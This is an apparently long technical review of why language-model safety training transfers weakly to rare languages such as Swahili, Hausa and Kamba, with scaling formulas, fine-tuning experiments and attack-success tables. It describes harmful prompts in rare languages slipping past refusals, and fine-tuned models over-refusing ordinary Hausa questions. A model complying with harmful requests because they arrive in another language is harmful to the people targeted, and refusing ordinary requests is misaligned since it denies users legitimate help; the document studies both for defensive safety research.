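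Fragmentation makes pre-training less efficient. At the ratio in the table, a billion tokens of Amharic hold about as much content as 170 million tokens of English, and the model has to work out the meaning of many words from pieces that mean nothing by themselves. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced XLM-R, a model for 100 languages, gives some idea of how much fragmentation lowers accuracy. Enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised average accuracy on a comprehension test by 2.8 points, with the total number of parameters unchanged.

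Still, fragmentation can't be the main reason for unsafe answers. In Câmara's comparison, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits Swahili less than Bengali (1.42 versus 1.69), but the GPT models that Zhang and colleagues tested often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

### Filtering and repetition

Developers have to find text in a language such as Yoruba before they can train a model on it. XLM-R's developers ran automatic language detectors over Common Crawl, then trained a language model in each language and used it to filter the documents. They used one snapshot of the crawl for English and twelve for every other language, because a single snapshot has so little text in languages such as Burmese and Swahili.

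Language detection is hardest for rare languages. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 410 million are English and 100,000 are Yoruba. A detector that mislabels one English page in 10,000 as Yoruba adds 41,000 English pages to the Yoruba data, which is then 29% English even if the detector finds every real Yoruba page. The developer can raise the detector's confidence threshold, but this also throws out real Yoruba pages, perhaps those full of English names and borrowed words. The second filter has a similar weakness, since a language model trained on little Yoruba can't reliably assess Yoruba prose.

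The amount of text needed depends on the model. The XLM-R developers found that training a useful BERT-type model usually took at least a few hundred megabytes of text, more than many languages have. BERT is an early design, and its models are much smaller than today's chatbots.

Developers partly make up for the shortage by sampling rare languages more often than their share of the text. XLM-R's sampling raised each language's share to the power of 0.3. If English has 400 times as much text as Yoruba, the model then trains on about six times as much English (400^0.3 ≈ 6). As a result, it trains on the same Yoruba pages many times.

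Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs, estimate what repetition is worth. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on D tokens of it, the effective amount of text is:

S(D) = D, when D ≤ U

S(D) = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], when D > U

Here λ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a language has 100 million unique tokens. Four passes come to 400 million tokens but count as only about 255 million, and no number of passes can count as more than 300 million. Repetition also affects languages that are not especially rare. In the web collection used in the study, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English, and for Hindi and Swahili the benefit of more training shrinks as the text repeats.

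### The curse of multilinguality

The languages in a multilingual model share its parameters, so adding one can help or harm the others. XLM-R's developers named the harm the curse of multilinguality. They trained models of one size on between 7 and 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved the results, especially in the rarer languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages, and overall accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

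Adding languages hurt larger models less. When the developers widened the model's layers, a 30-language version performed as well as the 7-language one. A 100-language version with even wider layers still performed worse, which the developers attributed to too many languages sharing a fixed-size vocabulary.

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 small models in over 250 languages to measure how adding text in other languages affects each one (*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*). A moderate amount helped a rare language about as much as adding up to 33% more of its own text. Large amounts did harm, and common languages did worse in every multilingual mixture. But the largest of these models had 45 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

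Longpre and colleagues went up to 8 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the loss, the model's average error in predicting text in a given language:

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

- **L**: the loss, where lower is better.
- **L∞**: the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text.
- **K**: the number of languages in training.
- **N**: the number of parameters.
- **D**: the number of tokens in the language in question.
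- **φ and ψ**: how the number of languages changes the need for parameters and for text.
- **A, B, α and β**: constants fitted to the results.

The estimated exponents are φ = 0.11 for model size and ψ = −0.04 for text. With four times as many languages, the part of the loss that comes from limited model size grows by about 16% (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16), while the part that comes from limited text shrinks by about 5% (4^−0.04 ≈ 0.95), because training on one language improves the model in others. To cover four times as many languages without losing quality, a developer needs about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is 32% less text per language.

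This calculation assumes that the developer draws equally on every language and leaves out the effect of repeated text, so it probably makes the curse of multilinguality look easier to offset than it is. Yoruba has fewer fresh tokens to train on than French, so a developer can't add it properly just by buying more computing power.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* reports no significant curse of multilinguality. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion of English, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the loss in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers gave the smaller languages a larger share, it rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. These figures show that adding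 languages does little harm to English if the amount of English text is protected. They don't show how well the models learn the other 399 languages, which share the remaining 60 billion tokens. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the curse to models' limited capacity and to noisy text in rare languages.

In principle, a language model has enough dimensions to represent every language. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* that the number of dimensions a perfectly shared space needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. In their construction, 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, and the internal representations of current models have thousands. The proof assumes that all languages express the same concepts, and it does not establish whether training will find such an arrangement.

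Bafna and colleagues trained small models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups to see what structure training does find. In four set-ups, the shared structure got steadily worse as they added languages. The four that held up better were mostly those in which the tested languages kept plenty of text. So a rare language mainly lacks data and the effort that goes with it, and to a lesser extent space in the model.

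### Shared meaning without translations

A model can apply what it learns in one language to another without ever seeing translated sentences. XLM-R learned by filling in hidden words in separate text from each of its 100 languages. The developers then trained it on XNLI examples in English only and tested it in 14 other languages. It got 73.9% right in Swahili and 73.8% in Urdu, compared with 89.1% in English and about 33% for guessing.

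Part of the likely explanation is that the languages share parameters. Yoruba and English sentences about banks both tend to mention money, accounts and queues, so parameters that capture the topic once can improve predictions in both languages. A model with limited capacity does better by reusing those parameters than by learning the same things separately for each language. Numbers, names, web addresses and borrowed words appear in both sets of text and give the model reference points for aligning the rest.

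Researchers test for structure shared across languages by comparing hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for a text at each layer. The simplest test checks whether translations have more similar hidden states than sentences with different meanings do. A stricter test, called retrieval, checks whether the nearest neighbour of, for example, a Yoruba sentence among many English sentences is its translation. Bafna and colleagues run this test for every pair of languages in their models. They also check whether each sentence's 20 nearest neighbours within its own language match those of its translation in a good English model.

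Their proof shows how these two properties can come apart. It gives each sentence a vector made of two parts, one for the concept and one for the language. When both parts have equal weight, the similarity between two sentences is:

similarity = (similarity of concepts + similarity of languages) / 2

Suppose the similarity between two sentence representations is the average of the similarity between their concept parts and the similarity between their language parts, with identical parts scoring 1. If two unrelated concepts score 0.6, and Yoruba and English score 0.8, then a Yoruba sentence scores (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 with its English translation and (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 with an unrelated Yoruba sentence. The translation is closer, so the space groups sentences by meaning.

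If the similarity between the language parts were only 0.5, the translation would score 0.75 and the unrelated Yoruba sentence would still score 0.8, so sentences would now group by language. The relations among Yoruba sentences would not change, so harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts would be as far apart as before. But both would be further from the English prompts on which the model learned to refuse.

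Researchers can also test a language model by decoding its middle layers. The model's last step turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and researchers can apply that step to a hidden state from a middle layer instead. Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2. When the prompt was in a language other than English, the middle layers often favoured the English word for the right answer, and only layers near the end favoured the word in the prompt's language. Wu and colleagues (2025) described the middle layers as a "semantic hub", where inputs with the same meaning have similar hidden states whatever their language, even when one input is computer code or an image. Both studies mainly covered widely used languages.

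Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose paper *LASA* includes Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions in several languages and measured whether the hidden states at each layer grouped better by language or by question. They used the silhouette score, which is (b − a) / max(a, b) for each hidden state, where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A state with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6, and a negative score means that the state is closer to another group than to its own. The states grouped by language in the early and late layers but by question in the middle layers, where the English, Swahili and Bengali versions of a harmful question formed one tight cluster.

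This is good evidence that the shared space includes at least some rare languages. But the score is an average, so it can be respectable even if a Swahili question lies far from its cluster. The model had also received safety and instruction training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. XLM-R's results do isolate it, but XLM-R is a much older and smaller kind of model.

### Where the shared structure thins

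Training data makes the clearest difference. XLM-R's predecessor, trained on Wikipedia text in 100 languages, scored 25 points lower in Swahili than in English. For XLM-R, which was trained on far more text, the gap was 15 points. The improvement can't be attributed to data alone, because XLM-R's developers also found that the earlier model had stopped training too soon. But when they compared Wikipedia with Common Crawl using the same model design, the larger Common Crawl collection still helped most in the rarer languages.

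Models also learn a language more easily alongside related ones. Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages and scored how much each partner sped up or slowed down learning of the other, with zero meaning no effect. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. On average, partners slowed learning, but less when the two languages shared a script (−0.23) than when they didn't (−0.39). Sharing a language family also improved the score. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

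Researchers disagree about why. Longpre and colleagues think that shared word fragments are a primary mechanism, which would explain the effect of script. Chang and colleagues found that similar grammar mattered most and overlapping vocabulary added little, but their models were much smaller, and the question is open. Both studies measure how well a model predicts text, which is only indirect evidence of where it places meanings.

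A closely related language seems to matter most when a language has hardly any text of its own. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on Slavic languages and others in Cyrillic script, with English or Russian as the dominant language. English and Russian worked about equally well when the dominant language made up less than 60% of the text. At 60% or more, Russian was slightly better, and a mixture of both was best.

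Few rare languages have a relative like Russian. Of the ten languages that each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, eight are Indo-European and the others are Chinese and Japanese. Yoruba, Igbo and Swahili have no relative among the ten. That fits Migone's finding that unsafe answers cluster in the Niger-Congo family, although bad translations may have contributed to that result.

The type of concept may also matter. According to Zhang and colleagues, Peng and Søgaard (2024) found that physical concepts line up less well across languages than abstract ones. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that requests about theft and weapons were often unexpectedly hard outside English, but Zhang's team couldn't inspect the models' hidden states, so the connection is a guess. If the two findings are connected, the shared space is weakest for some of the requests where a mistake could do the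 most physical damage.

### Close enough to understand, close enough to refuse

The claim that a model maps a rare language into the shared space is much weaker than the claim that it does so accurately enough to support a safety decision, as the similarity formula shows. Papers often treat the two as one claim.

If the value for Yoruba and English is still 0.8 and the Yoruba sentence asks for a letter that tricks a pensioner, that sentence scores 0.9 with its English translation. An unrelated English sentence about the weather scores (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. Because the translation scores 0.2 higher, the model can place the Yoruba request rather badly and still pass the retrieval test.

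The fraud request can also be compared with an English request for a letter that warns a pensioner about the same trick. The two requests share nearly all their content, so we assign their concepts a similarity of 0.95. The warning then scores (0.95 + 0.8)/2 = 0.875, only 0.025 below the correct translation. An error of 0.05 in the wrong direction would not affect the weather test, but it would put the fraud request closer to the harmless warning than to its correct translation. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general, because most tests of shared structure use ordinary sentences on different subjects, while a safety decision often depends on one detail of a request.

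The evidence supports the first claim for the rare languages that researchers have tested, such as Swahili, Urdu and Bengali. Thousands of others are untested, and the claim may well be false for some of them. GPT-4's responses missed the point of about a third of the prompts in Kamba, which suggests that the model often failed to extract even the gist, although bad translations may partly explain this.

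For the second claim, the best evidence is another experiment by Yang and colleagues. They trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their hidden states in the middle layers, using only English, Chinese and Korean examples, and then tested it in Swahili. How well it did depended on how well the underlying model handled Swahili in general, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The results followed this curve:

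safety accuracy = c · (1 − a · e^(−b · MMLU accuracy))

The constant c is the ceiling on safety accuracy, while a and b set how far below it a weak model starts and how fast accuracy rises toward it. Safety accuracy climbs quickly as a model's Swahili improves, then levels off. The curve fits the Qwen2.5 models closely (R² = 0.988), though a close fit is less impressive with three adjustable constants and only one family of models. The researchers saw similar curves for the Qwen3 models and for other languages.

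So the accuracy that a safety decision needs seems to come with general competence in a language, though a model can partly represent the language in the shared space well before then. Even when a model has a usable signal of harm, it may not refuse. In six rare languages, Aziz and colleagues could tell most harmful prompts from harmless ones using a pattern learned from common languages, but the harmful prompts scored lower than their counterparts in common languages, and the models often answered them.

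## Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples

To make a model refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a developer can fine-tune it on refusals in Hausa, or on refusals in English and other languages in the hope that it will then refuse in Hausa too. Researchers have tried both. Fine-tuning makes most recent models safer in most languages, including many that are missing from the training examples, but it helps much less in Swahili and some other rare languages. It is hard to judge how much less, because some researchers count garbled answers as refusals and others count them as failures.

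### Who writes the examples

Most of the safety data is in English. HH-RLHF, a collection from the AI company Anthropic, pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. PKU-SafeRLHF has about 70,000 prompts, each with two answers labeled for safety and category of harm.

Researchers usually use software to produce examples in other languages. Shen and colleagues translated HH-RLHF with the NLLB model they also used for their tests. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write refusals to English prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and then translate them into Chinese and Korean. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each prompt directly in English, Chinese, Arabic or Bengali. They call such data expensive, though the answers they used in SFT cost only $650. Paying fluent speakers to write or check the same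 answers would presumably cost far more.

Translation can spoil an example without making it ungrammatical. Suppose the software renders "a letter that tricks a pensioner into giving up her bank details" as "a letter that asks a pensioner for her bank details". The refusal paired with it now teaches the model not to write a letter that a bank might have good reason to send, and the model still hasn't seen the fraudulent request. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of softening in Hausa, where editors had to restore the harmful intent in machine-translated answers.

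Even a perfect translation of English safety examples covers only the harms that somebody described in English. For Hausa speakers in West Africa, Lemofouet and colleagues list conflict between Fulani communities and farmers, extremism linked to Boko Haram, manipulation by religious authorities, false claims about traditional medicine, and incitement to electoral violence. They included this list in the instructions for their automated grader, but their training examples all began as English prompts. A local harm could enter the training data only where an editor moved a Western scenario to a local setting, and they acknowledge that such harms may be underrepresented. The omission probably matters, because Inuwa-Dutse (2025), which they cite, found that an open model from OpenAI gave unsafe answers to Hausa prompts framed in the local culture, even though it seemed able to handle the language.

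### Ten thousand examples in Hausa

The Hausa study is a good example of what fine-tuning in the language itself can do. The paper's estimates of the number of Hausa speakers range from about 100 million to over 200 million.

Lemofouet and colleagues started from PKU-SafeRLHF and dropped four of its 19 categories (copyright, privacy violations, white-collar crime and animal abuse) because they considered them Western concerns or not prominent locally. They offer no evidence for this, and the claim is doubtful for privacy, since Hausa speakers' medical records can leak too. They used Google Translate to translate the remaining prompts, about 10,000, and their answers into Hausa. Human editors then corrected 3,000 of the examples in four passes, fixing the grammar, restoring lost meaning, adjusting the level of formality, and replacing Western organisations and situations with local ones. The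 other 7,000 were left unedited.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that can already follow instructions, one on the 3,000 edited examples and the other on all 10,000. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. They then trained each copy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tested the copies on 500 harmful Hausa prompts and 200 ordinary ones that native speakers had written, and used Gemini to grade the responses.

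In the table, quality is a score out of 100, with full marks for an answer in good Hausa that addresses the prompt and half marks for an awkward one. Helpfulness is scored the same way on ordinary prompts, with half marks for a partial answer.

| Version | Harmful prompts "refused" | Quality of those answers | Ordinary prompts refused | Helpfulness on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 2.1 | 9.6% | 25.6 |
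| SFT on 3,000 edited examples | 100% | 23.8 | 40.5% | 18.0 |
| SFT on all 10,000 | 100% | 35.0 | 24.5% | 26.0 |
| DPO after SFT on 3,000 | 100% | 2.3 | 11.0% | 25.5 |
| DPO after SFT on all 10,000 | 100% | 3.6 | 11.0% | 23.5 |

The first column of results does not reliably measure refusal, as Lemofouet and colleagues recognize, because Gemini could only label answers safe or unsafe, and nonsense counted as safe. When a prompt asked how to steal candles from the American chain Bath & Body Works, the original model rambled about the shop in broken Hausa, and this counted as a refusal. The version trained on all 10,000 examples did refuse, but then suggested ways to get the candles. That answer must also have counted as a refusal, since this version got a perfect score.

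SFT taught the model to write refusals in Hausa. Before training, Gemini rated fewer than 4% of the model's answers to harmful prompts as medium or high in quality. After SFT on all 10,000 examples, that share was 45%. It is unknown whether the model also became less harmful, because the original model's Hausa was too poor to do much harm.

SFT on the edited examples also made the model refuse too much. It turned down 40.5% of ordinary prompts, including a question about the name of Kano's traditional ruler. This was predictable, because the training examples paired harmful prompts with refusals and included no ordinary requests. Adding 7,000 more refusals lowered the rate to 24.5%. The reason is less obvious, but Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater variety of wording.

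The last two columns also contradict each other. The grader sorted answers to ordinary prompts into helpful, partial and refused. If the original model refused 9.6% of them, the other 90.4% earned at least half marks, so its helpfulness should be 45.2 or more. The table gives 25.6, and the other rows have the same problem. Perhaps the researchers counted refusals in a narrower way that they don't describe. A high helpfulness rating also doesn't mean an answer is correct. One prompt asked what *dahu* is (a food made from millet). The version trained on all 10,000 examples replied in fluent Hausa that it is an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated this helpful and high in quality.

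Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. The claim about DPO is hard to accept, because DPO seems to have mostly undone the SFT. After DPO, all the scores returned almost to their levels before any training, and the sample answers were again incoherent or in Chinese.

The study was also meant to test whether the quality of examples matters more than their quantity, but it can't show this because it compares 3,000 edited examples with those same 3,000 plus 7,000 unedited ones. A run on 3,000 unedited examples would have shown what effect the editing had.

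### How an English refusal can change a Yoruba answer

Few rare languages have even 3,000 edited examples, so most depend on training in other languages. The formula that SFT minimizes makes it clear how indirect this is:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(r_t | P, r_1, …, r_(t−1))

- **θ**: the model's parameters.
- **P**: a prompt from the training set.
- **r_t**: token number t of the answer that the developer wants.
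- **p_θ**: the probability that the model gives to that token, after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer.
- **Σ**: the sum over every token of every answer in the training set.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training but applies it only to the answers. If the model gives a probability of 5% to the first token of an English refusal, that token adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 90%, the token adds only about 0.1.

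When all the examples are in English, no term in the sum depends on Yoruba. The loss could fall to its minimum while the model went on writing the pensioner letter in Yoruba. What the model does in Yoruba changes only because it uses many of the same parameters for both languages. For one small training step, the effect is approximately:

change in Yoruba loss ≈ −η · (g_English · g_Yoruba)

Here η is the step size, and each g is a gradient, a list of numbers that measure how strongly the loss in that language responds to each parameter. The product in brackets is positive when the changes that make an English refusal more likely also make a Yoruba refusal more likely. When the product is zero, the English training has no effect on Yoruba refusals, and when it is negative, the training makes them less likely.

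A toy model connects this to the shared representation of meaning. In it, the refusal score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a prompt's hidden state, and the logistic function turns that score into a probability of refusal. The pensioner request starts with a score of −1.5 in both languages, so the model refuses it 18% of the time. Training on the English version changes each weight in proportion to the corresponding number in the English hidden state. This raises the English score by 3, to 1.5, so the model now refuses the English request 82% of the time.

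In Yoruba, the score rises by 3 times the overlap between the two hidden states. If the overlap is 0.9, the score reaches 1.2 and the model refuses 77% of the time. If the overlap is 0.4, it reaches only −0.3, and the model still complies more often than it refuses. Real models have many layers, and training changes their hidden states as well as their weights, but transfer depends on overlap in much the same way.

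Harmless Yoruba prompts also partly overlap with the English fraud request, so their refusal scores rise too. Developers counter this by adding ordinary requests with ordinary answers to the training set. Training on English examples makes English refusals more likely, but a Yoruba refusal begins with different tokens, so the model may refuse a Yoruba request in English or start a Yoruba sentence that it can't finish sensibly.

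### One translated set in ten languages

Shen and colleagues tested how much the languages of the safety examples contribute to the difference between languages. They translated HH-RLHF into five common and five rare languages and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on the combined set, balanced across languages. They also fine-tuned separate copies on English alone and on Kamba alone. For comparison, they tested Meta's official chat version, which had also been through RLHF. Meta hasn't disclosed which languages its safety data covered.

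The table shows the harmful rate, in per cent, for each version.

| Language | Base model | SFT in all ten | SFT in English only | SFT in Kamba only | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 52 | 43 | 79 | 30 |
| Chinese | 76 | 59 | 68 | 71 | 43 |
| Spanish | 79 | 54 | 73 | 78 | 36 |
| Portuguese | 76 | 60 | 68 | 78 | 35 |
| French | 70 | 62 | 76 | 68 | 34 |
| **Common, average** | **77.4** | **57.4** | **65.6** | **74.8** | **35.6** |
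| Halh Mongolian | 83 | 73 | 85 | 84 | 64 |
| Kamba | 74 | 73 | 76 | 75 | 44 |
| Igbo | 82 | 70 | 80 | 83 | 69 |
| Hausa | 89 | 69 | 85 | 87 | 49 |
| Urdu | 74 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 59 |
| **Rare, average** | **80.4** | **70.6** | **79.6** | **81.0** | **57.0** |

SFT in all ten languages lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in common languages and 9.8 in rare ones. The official chat model's harmful rate was 41.8 points below the base model's in common languages and 23.4 points below in rare ones. The gap between the two groups was therefore 3.0 points before safety training, 13.2 after SFT, and 21.4 in the chat model. The paper reports the two reductions for common languages as 23.0 and 44.8, each 3 points more than its own rates imply. It also reports an average of 81.6 for rare languages after English-only SFT, but the five figures average 79.6.

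Gains varied widely among both rare and common languages. Among the rare languages, Hausa improved by 20 points, as much as the average common language, while Kamba improved by only 1. French, a common language, improved by 8.

The single-language runs are more discouraging than Shen and colleagues' conclusion that SFT in a common language helps only common languages. English-only SFT mainly helped English, where the harmful rate halved. The average for the other four common languages fell only from 75.3% to 71.3%, and French got worse. If refusal hardly carried over from English to Spanish in this model, it was unlikely to carry over to Igbo. Training on Kamba alone didn't help even Kamba, although the rate in English fell by 7 points.

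The base model's harmful rates are based on few answers, because it stayed on topic for only 33.0% of prompts in common languages and 24.8% in rare ones. Changes of a few points may therefore not be meaningful. The next table gives the outcomes per 100 prompts, calculated the same way as for GPT-4 and averaged over each language group.

| Languages | Version | Harmful answers per 100 prompts | Refusals per 100 prompts | Irrelevant answers per 100 prompts |
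|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Base model | 25 | 8 | 67 |
| Common | SFT in all ten | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| Common | Official chat model | 32 | 58 | 9 |
| Rare | Base model | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Rare | SFT in all ten | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Rare | Official chat model | 21 | 16 | 63 |

In rare languages, the number of harmful answers didn't fall, but the harmful rate improved because the model refused more prompts that it would otherwise have answered irrelevantly. In common languages, the chat model gave more harmful answers than the base model because it understood far more of the prompts.

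The absolute figures also need caution, because a harmful rate of 30% in English is surprisingly high for Llama 2's chat version. Qin and colleagues tested the same version on the English MultiJail prompts, and it failed on about 1% of them. The two studies used different prompts, and the grader in the older study was instructed to call an answer harmful whenever the model engaged with the request, which may catch some harmless replies.

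### Whether pre-training is the bottleneck

Shen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is the shortage of rare-language text in pre-training. The base model was about equally harmful in both groups, so the gap arose during safety training. But the safety data was balanced, so a shortage of rare-language examples can't explain the gap. If even Kamba examples don't help in Kamba, the model presumably learned too little Kamba in pre-training to learn from them.

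Balancing the data rules out the explanation that rare languages simply had fewer examples. A comparison of two training methods weakens another explanation, that LoRA changes too few parameters to teach refusal in an unfamiliar language. Updating all the parameters produced a harmful rate of 70.0% in rare languages, compared with 70.6% for LoRA.

The languages had equal amounts of data, but NLLB's Kamba translations are probably much worse than its French ones, which could have weakened the training and distorted the test. If a model learned nothing from the Kamba examples, it may have been too weak in Kamba, or the examples may have been too poor to learn from. A small set of examples written by Kamba speakers would help to separate these explanations.

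The paper's most direct test compares ALMA, the version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pre-training, with the ordinary base model after both received the same SFT in ten languages. ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in rare languages, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary model, and 55.0% in common languages, compared with 57.4%. Both rates were 2.4 points lower for ALMA, so the gap between rare and common languages stayed at 13.2 points. ALMA's following rate was higher than the ordinary model's by 2.2 points in common languages and 1.6 points in rare ones.

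Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that more rare-language text in pre-training helps. An equal improvement in both groups is weak support for that, because relieving a shortage specific to rare languages should help those languages most. The paper reports only that ALMA's data included Flores-200, a collection of translations that contains rare languages, and doesn't give the amount of text in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian or Urdu. The result counts against the bottleneck theory if ALMA was trained on plenty of text in these five languages. If there was almost none, the comparison doesn't test the theory, and the small gains may have come from further training in general.

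### Fine-tuning newer models

In 2026 two teams ran SFT on newer models as a baseline for their own methods, and refusal carried over between languages much better than it had in Llama 2's base model. Yang and colleagues trained on examples in English, Chinese and Korean, and Qin and colleagues on examples in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Both tested the tuned models on MultiJail in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, which neither team had used for training. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that didn't get a safe answer) before and after SFT.

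| Study | Model | Ten-language average | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.0% → 7.3% | 46% → 38% | 9% → 4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% → 7.4% | 56% → 51% | 8% → 8% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% → 15.6% | 99% → 99% | 16% → 14% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 21.7% → 17.1% | 95% → 96% | 20% → 36% |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 21.2% → 8.5% | 70% → 51% | 39% → 6% |
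| Qin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, chat version | 22.0% → 26.0% | 32% → 95% | 10% → 7% |

In the first team's Qwen model, the rate fell to 0% or 1% in Thai, Arabic, Italian and Vietnamese, none of which was a training language. It fell from 27% to 13% in Bengali and hardly changed in Swahili. Unlike the Llama 2 base model, these models had already been trained by their developers to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so the new examples may have mostly strengthened behavior the models had already learned.

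The measured rate can depend heavily on how answers are counted. Before any additional training, Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 56% in Swahili in Yang and colleagues' study and 99% in Qin and colleagues'. Both teams used GPT-4o as the grader with similar instructions, but Yang's team allowed only two labels, safe and unsafe. Qin's team added a third, invalid, for unnatural or irrelevant answers, and counted these as successful attacks. Much of the 43-point difference therefore probably comes from garbled Swahili. Yang's team also found GPT-4o least reliable in Swahili, where it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small sample of Llama's answers.

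The SFT version of Qwen3-8B's 96% attack success rate in Swahili probably consists mostly of invalid answers rather than harmful help. After training with the team's own method, the same model had a rate of 64% in Swahili, of which 57 points were invalid answers and only 7 were unsafe ones. Qwen3-8B seems able to read some Swahili, since it scored 43% on multiple-choice questions in the language, where guessing would give 25%. Llama-3-8B scored only 36% but had a lower attack success rate, so a model's ability to pick the right answer is a poor guide to whether it can write one.

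SFT can also damage what a model already knows. Qwen3-8B's score on the Swahili questions fell from 43% to 29% after SFT, while its English score rose slightly. Its Bengali score fell about as much, even though Bengali was one of the training languages. Llama-3-8B had the best safety results in this group, but its average across 15 languages on the same exam dropped from 48% to 18%, which is worse than guessing and too low for a developer to release the model.

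Qin and colleagues updated every parameter, which may have made the damage worse. In the Llama 2 experiments, SFT of all parameters lowered the score on a general conversation test from 4.78 to 4.34 out of 10, while LoRA raised it to 5.00 with almost the same effect on safety. The newer SFT did the most damage to the official chat version of Llama 2. Its attack success rate tripled in Swahili and rose from 51% to 96% in Thai, which is not an especially rare language.

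The newer results partly support the idea of a bottleneck in pre-training. Refusal spread to most languages that the models handled well, but stayed weak in Swahili, which the Qwen models write badly. Pre-training can't be the whole explanation, though, because both teams found that the same models refused many more Swahili prompts after a different kind of fine-tuning. It brought Llama-3-8B down to 4%, compared with 51% after SFT, and Qwen2.5-7B down to 13% on the two-label count, also compared with 51%.

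## Reward models and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write the answers a model should give. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward model scores them. This could suit rare languages, because a developer who has no Yoruba refusals to train on can still reward the model for producing one. But the reward model has to distinguish good Yoruba answers from bad ones. When Shen and colleagues built a multilingual reward model in 2024, its accuracy in five rare languages was no better than chance. Other researchers have found that preference training in English alone makes models safer in many languages, though most of those languages have far more text online than Yoruba.

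### How a reward model learns to rank answers

For each preference pair, the reward model computes a score r⁺ for the answer that a person preferred and a score r⁻ for the other one. Training minimizes the ranking loss:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

The logistic function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the person would choose the first answer. Suppose someone preferred a refusal to the letter that tricks the pensioner. If the reward model scores the refusal 1.5 and the letter 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability of choosing the refusal is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With equal scores, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the letter scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31.

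The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses being compared. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, so nothing in this training makes a given score mean the same thing in Yoruba as in English.

The reward model also learns whatever the labels favour, and people don't always favour refusals. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between translated answers. The speakers agreed with the original English labels on 80–87% of pairs. In most disagreements, the speaker chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. Agreement rose to 94–98% after the researchers filtered the pairs and discussed the labels with the speakers. Anyone collecting preferences in Hausa would need to take similar care.

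### How rewards change the refusal rate

In the reinforcement learning stage, the training algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize:

J = E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

- **x and y**: a prompt and an answer that the model writes to it.
- **r(x, y)**: the reward model's score for the answer.
- **π(y|x)**: the probability of that answer under the model in training.
- **π_ref(y|x)**: its probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood after SFT.
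- **β**: the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference copy.
- **E**: the average over prompts and over the model's own answers.

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. Without the penalty, the model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

The probabilities that maximize the objective have a simple form:

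π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Each answer starts with its original probability. That probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, and all the results are then scaled to add up to 100%. If the only possible answers are a refusal and the letter, this becomes:

new odds of refusal = old odds × exp(gap / β)

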